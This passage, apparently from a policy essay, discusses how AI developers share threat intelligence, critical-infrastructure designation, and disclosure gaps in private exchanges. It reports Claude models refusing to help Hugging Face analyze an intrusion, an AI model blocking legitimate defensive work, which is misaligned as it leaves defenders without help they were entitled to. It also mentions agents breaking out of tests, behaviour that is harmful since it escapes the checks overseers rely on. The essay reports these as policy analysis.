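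AI developers lack access to some government channels for sharing threat intelligence. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation to add AI to the 16 industries that the US government treats as critical infrastructure. The designation would give developers access to real-time threat intelligence, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects that government agencies would fight over which of them should lead the work.

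Restricted sharing can shut out foreign defenders even when they use the same products. Microsoft's change in 2025 removed a possible source of leaks but also left honest Chinese security companies with less time to protect their customers. The government's June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 excluded foreign nationals regardless of what they wanted to use the model for.

BTPM reports that during an attack, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's leading Claude models to help analyze the intrusion, but they refused because their safeguards didn't distinguish between studying an exploit and launching one. The company used a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai instead. Safeguards meant to keep help from attackers therefore hindered a defender, while OpenAI's agents, running with fewer safeguards, were not hindered in this way.

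Developers could reduce this problem by approving defenders before an emergency and keeping staff on call to approve companies under attack. Loosening the checks would be risky. North Korean operators opened nine accounts with the data service Validin in about 15 minutes, and someone pretending to be a desperate victim might persuade a hurried reviewer to grant more access than that.

### What the public doesn't see

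A private exchange can improve security while hiding from the public how well its members behave. VulnCheck reports that Anthropic's Glasswing ledger still had the 1,611 entries it started with, although more than 150 findings were past the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's own policy. Some vendors may have needed more time to patch, but without updates, outsiders can't tell whether a delay protects users or only spares a vendor embarrassment.

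AI companies have also often taken weeks or months to disclose that agents had broken out of tests, and have sometimes done so only after independent researchers found the cases, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. In a private exchange, a developer could warn its competitors about such a case and consider its duty done without telling customers or legislators.

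The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes sharing, which is voluntary and continuous, from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority after a serious event. It argues that telling other members about a problem shouldn't by itself trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. That is a good argument for near misses and early warnings, but a company should have to report a serious incident whether or not it has told its competitors.

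An exchange could publish how many reports each member contributed, how long members took to fix the flaws, and how many reports had stayed secret past their deadline, all without revealing any attack methods. Members who contributed nothing would object to having their contribution counts published, but publishing them would also give those members a reason to start sharing.
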